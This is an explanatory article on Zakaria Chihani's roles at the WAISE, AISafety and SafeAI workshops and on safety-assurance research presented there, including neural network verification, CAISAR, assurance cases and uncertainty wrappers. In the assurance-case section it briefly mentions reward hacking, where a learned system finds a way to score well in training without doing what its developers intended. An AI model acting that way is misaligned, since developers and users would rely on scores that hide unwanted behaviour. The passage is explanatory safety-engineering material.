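# Zakaria Chihani and the WAISE, AISafety and SafeAI workshops

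## Chihani's roles at the three workshops, year by year

Zakaria Chihani is a computer scientist at CEA LIST, a French public research institute. He works on formal verification of neural networks, which uses mathematical proofs to establish what a network can and cannot do. He has helped organize WAISE, the International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, a one-day meeting about how to show that a system built with machine learning is safe enough to use. WAISE began in 2018, and two workshops on much the same problem followed within a year. SafeAI first met in Honolulu in January 2019, and AISafety first met in Macao that August.

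The workshops are held with different conferences, so their audiences differ. WAISE is part of SAFECOMP, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security, where safety engineers had been meeting for decades before they had to deal with neural networks (the 2019 conference was the 38th). AISafety is held with IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and SafeAI with the conference of AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, so both present safety work mainly to AI researchers.

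Chihani worked in logic before he worked on neural networks. He did his doctorate under Dale Miller in the Parsifal team at Inria Saclay, near Paris, on a project called ProofCert, and joined CEA as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015. On his undated page *Open positions at CEA in Formal Methods and AI*, he writes that he started and now leads his laboratory's work on AI safety. The page does not mention any of the workshops, so the evidence for his roles in them comes from committee lists, calls for papers and proceedings.

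One of the techniques on that page is abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact behaviour of a program with a larger, simpler set of behaviours that is certain to contain it. Chihani (2023) explained in *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods* that a property that holds for the larger set also holds for everything the model can do. Engineers had used the method on critical software and hardware for decades before anyone tried it on neural networks. Durand's thesis on abstract interpretation, which Chihani co-supervised with Caterina Urban at CEA LIST, applied over-approximations of neural networks to verification, robust training and explanation. The institute's interest is partly industrial, and CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks* (2026) gives railway networks and nuclear power plants as places where society depends on critical software.

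### Basic terms

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The WAISE 2019 papers appear in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (Romanovsky, Troubitsyna and colleagues, 2019), volume 11699 of Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science (LNCS). One of them has an example that shows why using learned components in safety-critical systems is awkward.

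In their paper, Xinwei Fang and Nikita Johnson of the University of York compare two kinds of driverless vehicle. The older kind follows planned paths, for instance by detecting a magnetic strip, and stays apart from people. The newer kind finds its own way and works among people, so it has to recognize them. No sensor directly measures whether something is a person. A camera provides colour values, and the vehicle has to judge from those. Developers find it hard to write a rule for this judgement, so they train a model to approximate one.

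That means the specification is missing. A specification defines which outputs are allowed for which inputs. For the older vehicle, an engineer could write one in a line: if the proximity sensor reports an object, stop. A rule for the newer vehicle that sounds just as clear, "stop for every person," does not define which patterns of pixels count as a person, which is what the learned component has to get right.

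Formal verification mathematically proves that a system meets a specification for every input the specification covers, while testing checks only the inputs somebody tried. A common specification for neural networks requires the network to give the same answer for an image and every version of it with small pixel changes. Proving this is a strong but narrow result. It doesn't apply to fog, for example, unless somebody has found a way to write fog into the specification.

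No single proof or test can settle whether the vehicle is safe, so safety engineers combine their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. They call it a safety case when the claim is safety. Celso Hirata and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani, in the same volume, describe the usual form as a hierarchy in which an overall claim rests on smaller claims, and those rest on evidence. Their definition ties the argument to a defined application in a defined environment, so an assurance case for a vehicle in a warehouse would not cover an identical vehicle on a public road.

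### Chairs and reviewers

A workshop chair, called an organizer at some of the workshops, organizes an edition and is responsible for its program. Program committee members have the smaller role of reviewing submissions. One person can hold both roles at once, as Chihani did in 2019.

A program committee member may do an afternoon or two of work, while a chair may work for a good part of a year. At WAISE 2020, the 34-member program committee received 20 papers, and each had at least three single-blind reviews. That makes at least 60 reviews, or about 1.8 per member. The five chairs selected the technical talks, arranged the accepted papers into sessions and wrote the introduction to the workshop's papers, which were published in Casimiro, Ortmeier and colleagues (2020), *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (LNCS volume 12235).

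### The record

The table shows whether Chihani is listed as a chair or organizer of each edition. Where only the proceedings give names, it shows whether he is listed as an editor. "List not found" means that no complete list of organizers or editors was found for that edition. A dash marks a year with no known edition.

| Year | WAISE | AISafety | SafeAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | not named | – | – |
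| 2019 | named | not named | not named |
| 2020 | named | list not found | not named |
| 2021 | list not found | not named | not named |
| 2022 | named | not named | not named |
| 2023 | list not found | not named | not named |
| 2024 | named | list not found | – |
| 2025 | list not found | – | – |

Huáscar Espinoza, Orlando Avila-García, Rob Alexander and Andreas Theodorou organized the first WAISE in 2018. Chihani chaired the second, in Turku, Finland, on 10 September 2019, with Theodorou, Simos Gerasimou of the University of York and Guillaume Charpiat of Inria. The four chairs also sat on the program committee.

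Presenters had ten minutes to pitch a paper, then a discussant criticized the session's papers, and a panel followed. In their introduction, the four chairs wrote that approaches to AI safety ranged from moral philosophy to engineering, and that safe machines would need both. They were most worried about systems that act on their own and whose statistical models nobody can inspect, such as autonomous vehicles and assistive robots. Chihani put his name to the introduction, but it is a joint text and therefore weak evidence of his personal views.

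The third edition was planned for Lisbon but moved online because of COVID-19. Chihani and Gerasimou stayed as chairs, and Avila-García, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin and Chih-Hong Cheng of the car-parts maker DENSO joined them. This time the chairs did not serve on the program committee. Charpiat, previously a chair, became a reviewer.

Both editions were small:

| Type of submission | 2019 submitted | 2019 accepted for talks | 2020 submitted | 2020 accepted |
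|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full papers | 11 | 7 | 15 | 8 |
| Short position papers | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Proposals for talks or sessions | 1 | none listed | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 10 | 23 | 13 |

The chairs gave an acceptance rate of 55% in both years, which is correct only if proposals for talks are excluded: 10 of 18 papers were accepted in 2019 and 11 of 20 in 2020. Dividing the same accepted papers by all submissions gives 53% and 48%. The official rate also doesn't count three papers that the 2019 committee accepted as posters. The Springer volume includes those three in full, so 13 of the 18 papers from 2019 were published, or 72%, compared with 55% in 2020. By that measure, WAISE became more selective in Chihani's second year as chair.

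Still, neither figure indicates quality in the way a low acceptance rate at a large conference might. Erwin Schoitsch, who oversaw the SAFECOMP workshops in both years, wrote in both prefaces that the workshops chose papers by different criteria from the main conference because they wanted work in progress and potentially controversial topics. WAISE did well among these workshops. It supplied 13 of the 34 papers in the 2019 volume, more than any of the four other workshops, and 11 of 31 in 2020, when only the much older workshop on dependable embedded systems had more.

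WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2022), for the fifth edition in Munich, and its *Call for Contributions* (2024), for the seventh in Florence, list the same five organizers as in 2020, including Chihani. A call is slightly weaker evidence than a volume of proceedings, because it goes out months before the workshop (in 2022, papers were due on 6 May and the workshop met on 6 September) and the committee can change in between. But since the committee was the same in all three years, it was probably a standing team.

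If so, Chihani very likely also helped to organize the editions in between, in York in 2021 and Toulouse in 2023. *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2021 Workshops* (Habli, Sujan and colleagues, 2021) covers the York edition, and *Computer safety, reliability, and security* (Guiochet, Tonetta and colleagues, 2023) covers the Toulouse one. Chihani's role in those two years is a guess from the pattern, so the table does not count them. The table also leaves out the eighth edition, in Stockholm in September 2025, where the same guess is shakier because no later list confirms that the team stayed together.

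The 2024 call also lists a topic that was not in the 2022 call, "Formal methods for trustworthy AI", which is Chihani's field. Nothing in the call shows who proposed the topic, and by 2024 any of the five might have.

### AISafety and SafeAI

Chihani is not among SafeAI's listed organizers for 2020 through 2023, and he did not edit the proceedings of the first SafeAI, in 2019. His institute, CEA LIST, is nonetheless well represented on the workshops' committees. Espinoza, who was then at CEA LIST, comes first of eight organizers in SafeAI's *Organizing Committee* list for 2020, and SafeAI had the same eight in 2021. Gabriel Pedroza, also of CEA LIST, comes first in SafeAI's *Committees* list for 2022 and in its list for 2023.

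He was not a SafeAI reviewer in 2021 or 2022 either. The program committee had 41 members in 2021 and 49 in 2022, several of them from CEA LIST, and Gerasimou, his fellow chair at WAISE, served both years. Chihani did co-write a paper on assurance cases for SafeAI 2023.

The evidence for AISafety is weaker because it comes from lists of proceedings editors, not committee lists. Organizers usually edit the proceedings, so the two groups tend to overlap heavily, but they can differ. Chihani is not among the eight editors in the *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography. The next available editor lists are for *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2021* (Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) and *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022), and he is on neither. In 2023 AISafety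 merged for a year with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning, and he is not among the joint volume's fourteen editors in dblp's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)* entry.

Editors' lists leave out reviewers, so Chihani may well have reviewed for AISafety at some point. His laboratory, CEA-List, says its researchers presented CAISAR, the platform his team develops for checking AI systems, at the workshop.

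## Specifying, verifying and testing neural networks

CAISAR can only check a trained model against a written specification. Safety engineers also want specifications because many of the methods in their standards don't work without one. Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo made this case at WAISE 2019, the first edition that Chihani chaired. Their paper, *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications*, is in the volume that Romanovsky and colleagues edited.

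ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, recommends software development methods rather than setting a maximum error rate. The assumption is that careful enough development brings the error rate down to an acceptable level. Salay and Czarnecki found that up to three quarters of the recommended verification methods and half of the testing methods need a specification. A manufacturer that trains a pedestrian detector from examples, without a specification, could therefore be unable to use most of these methods.

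The training examples can't serve as the specification, because they are finite in number and nobody can guarantee that they are representative. A specification covers every input of some kind, including those nobody thought to photograph. A good fit to the training data doesn't count as verification either, because the network was trained to produce that fit.

### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki's answer is to write down as much as possible and train for the rest. For a function $F$ with inputs $I$, a specification is a pair of conditions such that

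$$\forall I \in \mathcal{I}:\; I \models \mathit{pre} \;\Rightarrow\; \langle I, F(I)\rangle \models \mathit{post}$$

Every input that meets the precondition must yield an output that meets the postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one rules out some outputs but can still allow several.

In their example, standing and having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is sufficient for an object to be a pedestrian, so a detector that misses such an object has failed. The condition isn't necessary, because a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian too. Being less than 8 feet tall is necessary, so a detector that reports a 9-foot pedestrian is wrong, but it isn't sufficient, because most dustbins are also under 8 feet.

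Both rules have exceptions. A person on stilts can be over 8 feet tall, and a mannequin has the right limbs. Salay and Czarnecki accept that such rules hold only with high likelihood. A harder problem is that the first rule explains "pedestrian" in terms of "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define in pixels. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a wire-frame model of the body is a better language for this kind of input than logical sentences.

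Another kind of rule can be written down and checked without defining what a pedestrian is. For example, if a detector finds a pedestrian in an image, it should still find one after someone shifts the whole image one pixel to the right. The same goes for adding snow, but only up to a point. Most of the properties researchers have since proved about learned components are of this kind.

### Proofs for tree ensembles

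John Törnblom and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani of Linköping University gave an example at the same workshop, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*. They worked with a simpler model than a neural network. A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests on single input values, and each path through it ends at a leaf that holds an output. The leaves divide the input space into boxes, with one output per box. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. A random forest averages them, and a gradient boosting machine adds them.

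A verifier can check a single tree box by box. For an ensemble it has to consider combinations of boxes, one from each tree. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, so 25 such trees allow up to $2^{250}$ combinations. Many of those are impossible because the boxes don't overlap, but finding out which ones is itself a lot of work. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani avoid most of it as follows:

1. Start with a region of inputs, such as a test image together with every version of it within some small change.
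2. Compute rough bounds on the ensemble's output over the region. The bounds may be too wide but are never too narrow.
3. If every output within the bounds gives the right label, the region passes. If none does, it fails.
4. If some do and some don't, pick one tree, split the region along that tree's boxes, and return to step 2 with each piece. The chosen tree now has a single known output on each piece, so the bounds get tighter.

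Once every tree has been picked, the bounds are exact, so the procedure always reaches an answer given enough time. It saves work on the regions it settles before then.

They first tried it on models that predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Checking the largest random forest, with 25 trees of depth 15, took 2 seconds, compared with 1,637 seconds for their previous method. With 20 trees, accuracy rose from 85.8% at depth 5 to 93.0% at depth 15, but the share of test cases in which no 5% change to the inputs could cause an error fell from 65.6% to 34.1%. The most accurate of the six forests was also the least robust, which ordinary testing would have missed.

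The second trial used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel's brightness to change by about 0.5%. For gradient boosting machines, the speed-up was modest, at 1.1 to 3.8 times based on the published running times, although the speed-up stated in the paper is 1.4 to 4.9. One random forest, with 50 trees of depth 10 and an accuracy of 94.7%, was tested in two ways. When the changes could affect only a patch of 5 by 5 pixels at a time, 80.8% of the test images were robust, and the check took about a minute and a half. When they could affect the whole image, 31.4% were robust, and the check took about two hours. Both results are proven for the same forest and images and differ only in the specification, so "verified as robust" is hard to interpret without knowing what changes the verifier allowed.

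The proofs also cover only images close to the test images. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani concede that far more images than these look like a digit, and that the lack of complete specifications is an open problem.

### CAISAR

There are far more verifiers for neural networks than for tree ensembles. By 2022, researchers had produced, upgraded or abandoned more than 20 tools in under five years, with different techniques and input formats. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti, Chihani and two colleagues, 2022) presented a platform to bring some of them together.

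A user of CAISAR writes the problem once, in WhyML, a language that the older program-verification platform Why3 already used. The problem states that for every input $x$ that satisfies $P$, the output $f(x)$ must satisfy $Q$, which is almost the same form as Salay and Czarnecki's formula. CAISAR then translates it for each prover. Marabou, for instance, looks for counterexamples, so CAISAR has it search for an $x$ that satisfies $P$ but whose output violates $Q$. If several provers run on one problem, CAISAR reports which succeeded and which failed.

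The first version also supported SAVer, which handles an older type of classifier called a support vector machine, along with general-purpose logic solvers and CEA-List's own PyRAT, which uses abstract interpretation. One of the tools, AIMOS, tests models but doesn't prove properties of them. Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one. AIMOS mirrored the inputs and checked whether the advice was mirrored too, as it should be. The match rate was 99.8% at best, but only 89.7% when the original advice was "clear of conflict".

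By 2025 CAISAR could translate specifications for nine verification tools. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) argues that provers have improved faster than the language used to write specifications for them. The usual format is VNN-LIB, which the field's annual competition, VNN-Comp, has adopted. It handles only one network at a time and can express little beyond upper and lower bounds on inputs and outputs. CAISAR works around these limits by building a larger network that contains the original networks and some of the arithmetic from the specification. It can then send a prover an ordinary VNN-LIB query about the larger network.

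ACAS Xu's engineers wrote their rules in physical quantities. For example, if the other aircraft is far away and slow, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below 1,500. The networks take rescaled inputs, so provers normally check a rescaled rule, and an error in the conversion could make a correct proof irrelevant. CAISAR can instead put the conversion inside the network and leave the engineers' rule unchanged.

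Properties in the engineers' form are harder for provers to settle. Alberti and colleagues tested ten ACAS Xu properties in both forms. PyRAT settled six of them in the rescaled form but only two in the engineers' form, and ran out of time on the others. PyRAT is a competitive prover that came second in VNN-Comp in 2024, as CEA-List announced in *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition*. Another prover, nnenum, settled all ten in the rescaled form, but settled seven and crashed on three in the engineers' form.

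A third, the Python version of Marabou, reported counterexamples to four properties that actually hold. False alarms like these waste time, whereas a false proof could let an unsafe system through. But someone using only one prover would have had no easy way to notice the errors, which is a good argument for running several. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) warns that even verifiers that are exact in theory have bugs and rounding errors. She describes a remedy in which the verifier outputs its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Researchers have built one such checker and proved it correct.

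In practice, provers still mostly fail to verify properties that involve two networks. Alberti and colleagues specified one in which the output of the first network feeds the second. Two of three provers timed out after an hour, and the third failed to prove it, probably because it had found a counterexample. Every prover timed out on a property that compares the outputs of two networks.

CAISAR 5.0, which OCaml's *package caisar* (2025) dates to 19 December 2025, added properties that cover a whole input domain instead of the neighbourhood of given examples. But in April 2026 CEA-List wrote that the benchmarks for neural network verification favour a very specific class of problems, far from what industrial users need. CEA-List has an interest in making this claim because it proposes CAISAR as the solution, but the timeouts in its own experiments also support the claim.

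### Testing without a specification

Developers who can't write a specification can still test, but they have to decide when to stop. For ordinary software, they often measure coverage, such as the share of the program's statements that the tests have run. The equivalent for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. If it worked, high coverage would be a sign that the tests contained all the relevant cases.

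Stephanie Abrecht and colleagues, from Bosch and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, tested that hope at WAISE 2020 in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and Its Application to Test Generation*. They trained a small network on all ten MNIST digits and examined the 500 neurons in the last layer before the output. A neuron counted as covered if its output rose above zero for at least one test image. If late layers encode meaningful features of the input, as is commonly believed, a test set containing only one of the digits should leave many of these neurons uncovered.

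| Digits in the test set | Coverage, standard images | Coverage, shifted and rotated images |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 99.0% | 100% |
| Only 0 | 92.6% | 99.2% |
| Only 5 | 94.6% | 99.4% |
| Only 9 | 89.6% | 99.2% |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 99.0% | 100% |

On the standard images, the full test set covered 495 neurons. Images of the digit 5 alone covered 473, and images of four digits were enough to cover all 495. High coverage therefore did not show that the tests were varied, at least for someone who needs all ten digits recognized.

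The measure also depends heavily on what counts as a neuron. LeNet-5, a classic small network, has 258 neurons under one published definition and 8,094 under the one that Abrecht and colleagues used. Under the coarser definition, a few test images covered the whole first layer of their network, whether or not the network had been trained.

These networks were small and the images easy, and the researchers acknowledge that deeper networks may behave differently. Low coverage can still be informative. The standard test images left 58 neurons in the first layer uncovered because MNIST digits are centered, and shifted images covered those neurons. Simple shifts and rotations also beat DeepXplore, a method that generates tests specifically to raise coverage, on most of the layers compared.

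Abrecht and colleagues conclude that testers also need to measure how well their tests cover meaningful features of the input. For a pedestrian detector, that presumably means listing features such as night, rain and wheelchairs. Whoever writes that list is already close to having a partial specification.

### The problem of perception

The main objection to verifying neural networks is that perception tasks are hard to specify, and the people who build verifiers largely agree. Alberti and colleagues write that for images and text, specifying what the network should do is often impractical, if not impossible. They think this is why the field has concentrated on local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input don't change the output. This requirement is precise and applies to any classifier, but it is weak, since a detector that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image satisfies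 it. A useful version must also require the correct label, which someone has to supply for each input.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a specification should apply only to inputs the network could really encounter, because there is no reason to demand any particular behaviour on random noise. But in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of those inputs. Researchers usually approximate them with small regions around the training examples, so the proofs don't cover realistic inputs that the training data missed.

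Controllers can be easier to specify because inputs such as distance and speed are already numbers with a physical meaning. Komendantskaya gives the example of a network that controls the braking of a car behind another car. If the cars are closing at speed $v$ and the rear car can brake at rate $B$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2B$ to avoid a collision, which is 10 metres at 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared. The specification requires the network to brake at least as hard as $B$ whenever the gap is larger than this distance. Together with the equations of motion, this is enough to prove that the cars never collide. If the distance comes from another network that processes camera images, the proof depends on the assumption that the other network is right.

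The best defence of specifications is that even a partial one rules out some failures, and engineers can use it while the system is running. Salay and Czarnecki describe a fallback that treats anything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian when the trained classifier has low confidence. The car would stop for a lot of other objects, such as dustbins, but it would miss very few people in those cases. The fallback doesn't help when the classifier is confident and wrong, because only low confidence triggers it.

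They also suggested that a system that can't determine whether something is a pedestrian might still recognize it as a moving object. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) build a similar idea into the verifier in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*. In their example, the bounds on a network's scores for a slightly altered road sign are 1 to 3 for "stop" and 2 to 4 for "yield". The ranges overlap, so a conventional verifier has to split the problem further or return "unknown". If an analyst has grouped both signs as safety-critical, the verifier can at least prove that the network won't classify the sign as a speed limit.

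How useful that is depends on the grouping. A car that only yields at a stop sign can still cause a crash, so Marzari and colleagues suggest that the car slow down and stop in either case. Many useful rules about perception, like the one about height, hold only most of the time. Salay and Czarnecki noted in 2019 that traditional software verification rarely deals with probabilities, so it offers little help with such rules for a pedestrian detector.

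## Arguing for safety with assurance cases and uncertainty estimates

Even a perfect proof about a pedestrian detector can't show that a vehicle is safe, because whether the vehicle injures someone also depends on its speed and brakes, how dust affects the camera and how people behave around it. A test drive involves all of these, but only in the conditions of that day. An assurance case therefore combines proofs, tests, design reviews and operating records, each of which addresses some of the ways the vehicle could fail.

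For conventional machines, this works because engineers can divide a safety requirement into smaller ones and test those. At WAISE 2019, in *Three Reasons Why*, Fang and Johnson used their two driverless vehicles to explain why learned components are different. For the older vehicle, which follows a magnetic strip, the sensed data differ from the real situation $S$ only by a sensing error:

$$\hat{S}(X) + \varepsilon_s = S$$

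Here $X$ is the sensor input and $\hat{S}(X)$ is the sensed data. Engineers can look for the causes of $\varepsilon_s$, set a limit on it and test whether the sensor stays within the limit. For the newer vehicle, which has to recognize a person, the data also pass through a learned function $F$ with an error of its own:

$$F(\hat{S}(X)) + \varepsilon_F = S$$

$\varepsilon_F$ depends on the training data, the accuracy of the sensor and the model's parameters. Nobody knows how to trace a requirement like "don't hit people" back through $F$ to a requirement on the camera, so good test results for the camera are little evidence that the vehicle will stop.

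The newer vehicle also lacks an easily overlooked protection. People learn to keep off the older vehicle's fixed path, but the newer one plans its own route. Fang and Johnson want designers to study such habits and build an equivalent protection into the newer vehicle.

They sort the difficulties into three challenges, one of which is that the standards require tests that ignore context. A learned component can pass all of these tests, including timing analysis, and still behave unsafely. Checks on the code won't reveal what researchers call reward hacking, where a system has found a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

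Some descriptions of the context also have no test. Researchers have proposed claims that suit learned components better, such as that a function stays robust when operating conditions drift away from the training data, but it isn't clear what evidence would support such a claim.

The remaining challenge is to connect claims about a component to the safety of the whole system. A detector that misses a person behind a fence harms nobody, while another may meet its target error rate but make its few errors when they are most dangerous.

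### An assurance case from top to bottom

Engineers often start from an assurance case pattern, a reusable structure of claims with blanks for the details of a particular system. Ernest Wozniak and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, presented one at WAISE 2020 in *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components*. They tried it on a car's pedestrian avoidance system.

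The top claim is that the system is safe in a given context. Below it are claims about hardware, software and machine learning, which they treat as a third technology beside the two that ISO 26262 covers. The main requirement on the learned component is to take raw camera images and draw an accurate box around each perceived pedestrian within 20 metres. Four lines of argument support the claim that it does so:

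- The engineers have divided the requirement correctly into smaller ones, such as detecting partly hidden pedestrians.
- The data are suitable. The labels are right, the training and test images don't overlap, and the images include unusual cases, such as a mother carrying a small child.
- The design suits the requirement and the car's hardware, and it can manage failures.
- The trained model is robust, works on the car's own computer and is sufficiently well understood.

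A verification result would fit under the last of these. The claim that the model is robust rests partly on a narrower claim that it withstands adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes designed to fool it. A proof of local robustness is good evidence for that narrower claim, but it doesn't support the neighbouring claims about unusual situations or show whether the labels are right. For the labels, Wozniak and colleagues suggest comparing automatic ones with human ones.

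The component has to connect to the whole system because whether 20 metres is enough depends on the car's speed. At a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, a car that reacts instantly can stop within 20 metres from about 50 km/h. At 70 km/h it needs about 38 metres, so even a detector that always meets its requirement would be too late. The safety case therefore needs a separate argument that the car drives slowly enough.

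The word "perceived" is also a problem, because a detector that perceives nobody would literally meet the requirement. Wozniak and colleagues presumably meant "visible", the word they use elsewhere, but the slip shows that a carefully structured argument can still contain a carelessly worded claim. They also don't say that their list of claims is complete, and they expect completeness to come only from a consensus among stakeholders, as it did for hardware and software in ISO 26262.

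Some of the claims need substantial arguments of their own. For the claim that people can interpret the model, Francis Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York presented a separate argument pattern at the same workshop. The pattern requires a suitable method of explanation, in a suitable format, for the right people at the right time. Their example is a DeepMind system for eye disease, in which one network turns a scan into a map of the tissue and a second turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians can check the map because they already work with such maps, although nobody has explained how either network works internally. Ward and Habli warn that explanations produced after the fact can mislead users even when they closely match the model's behaviour.

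### How much confidence evidence earns

Simon Burton and colleagues, from Bosch and York, dealt with the strength of evidence at WAISE 2019. They attach a confidence argument to a link in the main argument, to explain why the evidence there deserves trust. The learned component has a contract: when the inputs meet some assumptions $A$, the outputs must meet guarantees $G$ with a probability above $c$. The evidence is a measurement $E$ on a sample $S$ of inputs, such as the share of tests that the model passes. In simplified form, the evidence counts if

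$$E(S) > t \;\Rightarrow\; P(G \mid A) > c$$

where $t$ is the target for the measurement. Engineers can usually establish the left side. The confidence argument has to justify the arrow, and Burton and colleagues assess it with four questions. Their answers for two common kinds of evidence are roughly these:

| Question | Results on a test set | Proof of robustness to small changes |
|---|---|---|
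| Can it reveal the faults that matter? | It gives an overall error rate but can miss systematic faults | It finds only faults that such changes cause |
| Is the measurement relevant to real use? | Yes, if the test images resemble what the car's camera will produce | The link to overall performance is unclear |
| Is the sample representative? | It probably shares the biases of the training data, and it can lack rare critical cases | The check around each image is exhaustive, but a lot depends on the choice of images |
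| Do the results extend to other inputs? | Only as far as the size and spread of the data allow | No clear method exists |

They also ran an experiment on pedestrians whose legs are hidden. They trained a small network on street scenes and picked out ten of its internal feature maps that react to the lower body. On 383 test images from Munich, these maps were active for 80 to 85% of the lower bodies when they were visible, but for at most 25% when the researchers masked them. This is weaker evidence of a fault than it looks, because they chose maps that react to legs and measured the maps' activity, not how many pedestrians the network missed. But it gives testers a reason to include many more images of people behind parked cars and pushchairs, and an overall error rate would not have given them that reason.

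Tests and proofs only partly make up for each other's weaknesses, because both often start from the same images. If none of those images shows a wheelchair, neither the tests nor the proofs cover wheelchairs. Two results from the same flawed data set may therefore be little stronger as evidence than one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against pooling evidence without checking for dependence and common causes of failure.

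### Uncertainty wrappers

A car's detector may be much less accurate in heavy rain than on average, so its average error rate is of limited use in those conditions. Michael Kläs and Lena Sembach of the Fraunhofer institute IESE proposed a remedy at WAISE 2019 called an uncertainty wrapper. This software leaves an existing model unchanged and adds to each output an estimate of the probability that it is wrong.

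The estimate covers three sources of error. The model makes some mistakes even with good inputs, poor inputs cause more, and the model may be running in conditions for which nobody built or tested it. The wrapper works like this:

1. Engineers choose factors that the car can measure, such as rain, speed and distance.
2. A decision tree uses the factors to divide past cases into groups with similar error rates.
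3. On fresh data, the engineers count how often the model is right in each group. They use a cautious lower limit on that share, $p_Q$, which is further below the observed share when there are fewer cases.
4. A separate check estimates the probability $p_{SC}$ that the car is within the intended conditions, for instance by looking at its GPS position.

Leaving out a small correction for conditions that nobody can check, the uncertainty is

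$$u = 1 - p_{SC}\,p_Q$$

The formula assumes the worst about unintended conditions, namely that the model is never right there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stop-sign recognizer was right in 380 of 400 fresh cases (95%) in the group "rain, high speed". The lower limit at 95% confidence is 92.9%. If the probability $p_{SC}$ that the car is within the intended conditions is 99%, then $u = 1 - 0.99 \times 0.929$, or about 8%. With 38 of 40 cases right, the observed share would be the same, but the lower limit would be 86.0% and $u$ would be about 15%. If the recognizer is meant only for Germany and the GPS position is in France, $p_{SC}$ is zero and $u$ is 100%.

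In a WAISE 2020 paper, Kläs and Lisa Jöckel built such a wrapper around YOLOv3, a general-purpose object detector, and tested it on pedestrians in a driving simulator. The wrapper rejected 17% of the test cases as outside the intended conditions and sorted the rest into 16 groups. At a confidence level of 99.99%, the estimated uncertainty was 3.5% for pedestrians within about 7 metres and 38% for one group at 9 to 11 metres in wet conditions. The estimates were too optimistic in all 16 groups without fresh data for step 3, in 9 groups with fresh data but no cautious limit, and in none with both.

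That is a good result, though it comes from simulated images. The estimates are also averages over a group. If wheelchair users make up 1% of nearby pedestrians and the detector misses all of them, an estimate of 3.5% can be correct for the group but far too low for wheelchair users. The usual statistics also treat each case as independent, but in video, a detector that misses someone in one frame will often miss the same person in the next.

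A wrapper lets the rest of the car respond to the detector's uncertainty, for example by slowing down when the detector can't rule out a stop sign, but the wrapper doesn't improve the detector either.

### Combining measures into one score

Chihani co-wrote *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) for SafeAI. The paper describes a method from Confiance.ai, a French research program on AI for critical systems, for turning many such measures into one overall assessment. Assessors first arrange the attributes of trustworthiness in a tree, with branches for technology, interaction with people, ethics and outside bodies such as certifiers. They then choose a measurement for each attribute, convert every measurement to a scale from 0 to 1, and combine the results.

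The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one detector scores 0.95 for accuracy, 0.80 for explainability and 0.35 for robustness, and another scores 0.70 for all three. With equal weights, both get 0.70, although the first may fail in rain. Taking the lowest score, which Mattioli and colleagues also list as an option, would expose that weakness but discard the other scores.

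They object to weighted sums for a different reason: these treat the criteria as independent. But improving one attribute can make another worse, and two attributes can overlap so much that the sum counts the same strength twice. A radar chart keeps the scores separate but doesn't show how they affect each other. They suggest the Choquet integral, an extension of the weighted sum that can also weight combinations of criteria. Somebody still has to choose those weights, and in 2023 the team described this step as "work in progress". In *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*, Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) returned to it with different mathematics and a shorter list of criteria (robustness, uncertainty and monitoring). Chihani was not a co-author of that paper.

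The measurements can go wrong before anyone combines them. Mattioli and colleagues write that a precision close to 1 means that a model missed no true positives, but that describes recall, whereas precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A pedestrian detector with perfect precision never mistakes a dustbin for a person, but it may still miss half the people on the road. A reader who sees only the final score cannot notice this mix-up. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) goes further and rejects the idea that any single measurement can express confidence in an assurance case.

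### Good arguments on weak evidence

Assurance cases have a similar weakness, because a neat hierarchy of claims can make poor evidence look sound. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that a well-formed case can still fail because its evidence doesn't justify the confidence required. This is more likely because the people who write a case usually want it to succeed. Diemert, Shortt and Weber write in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) that such confirmation bias has contributed to severe accidents.

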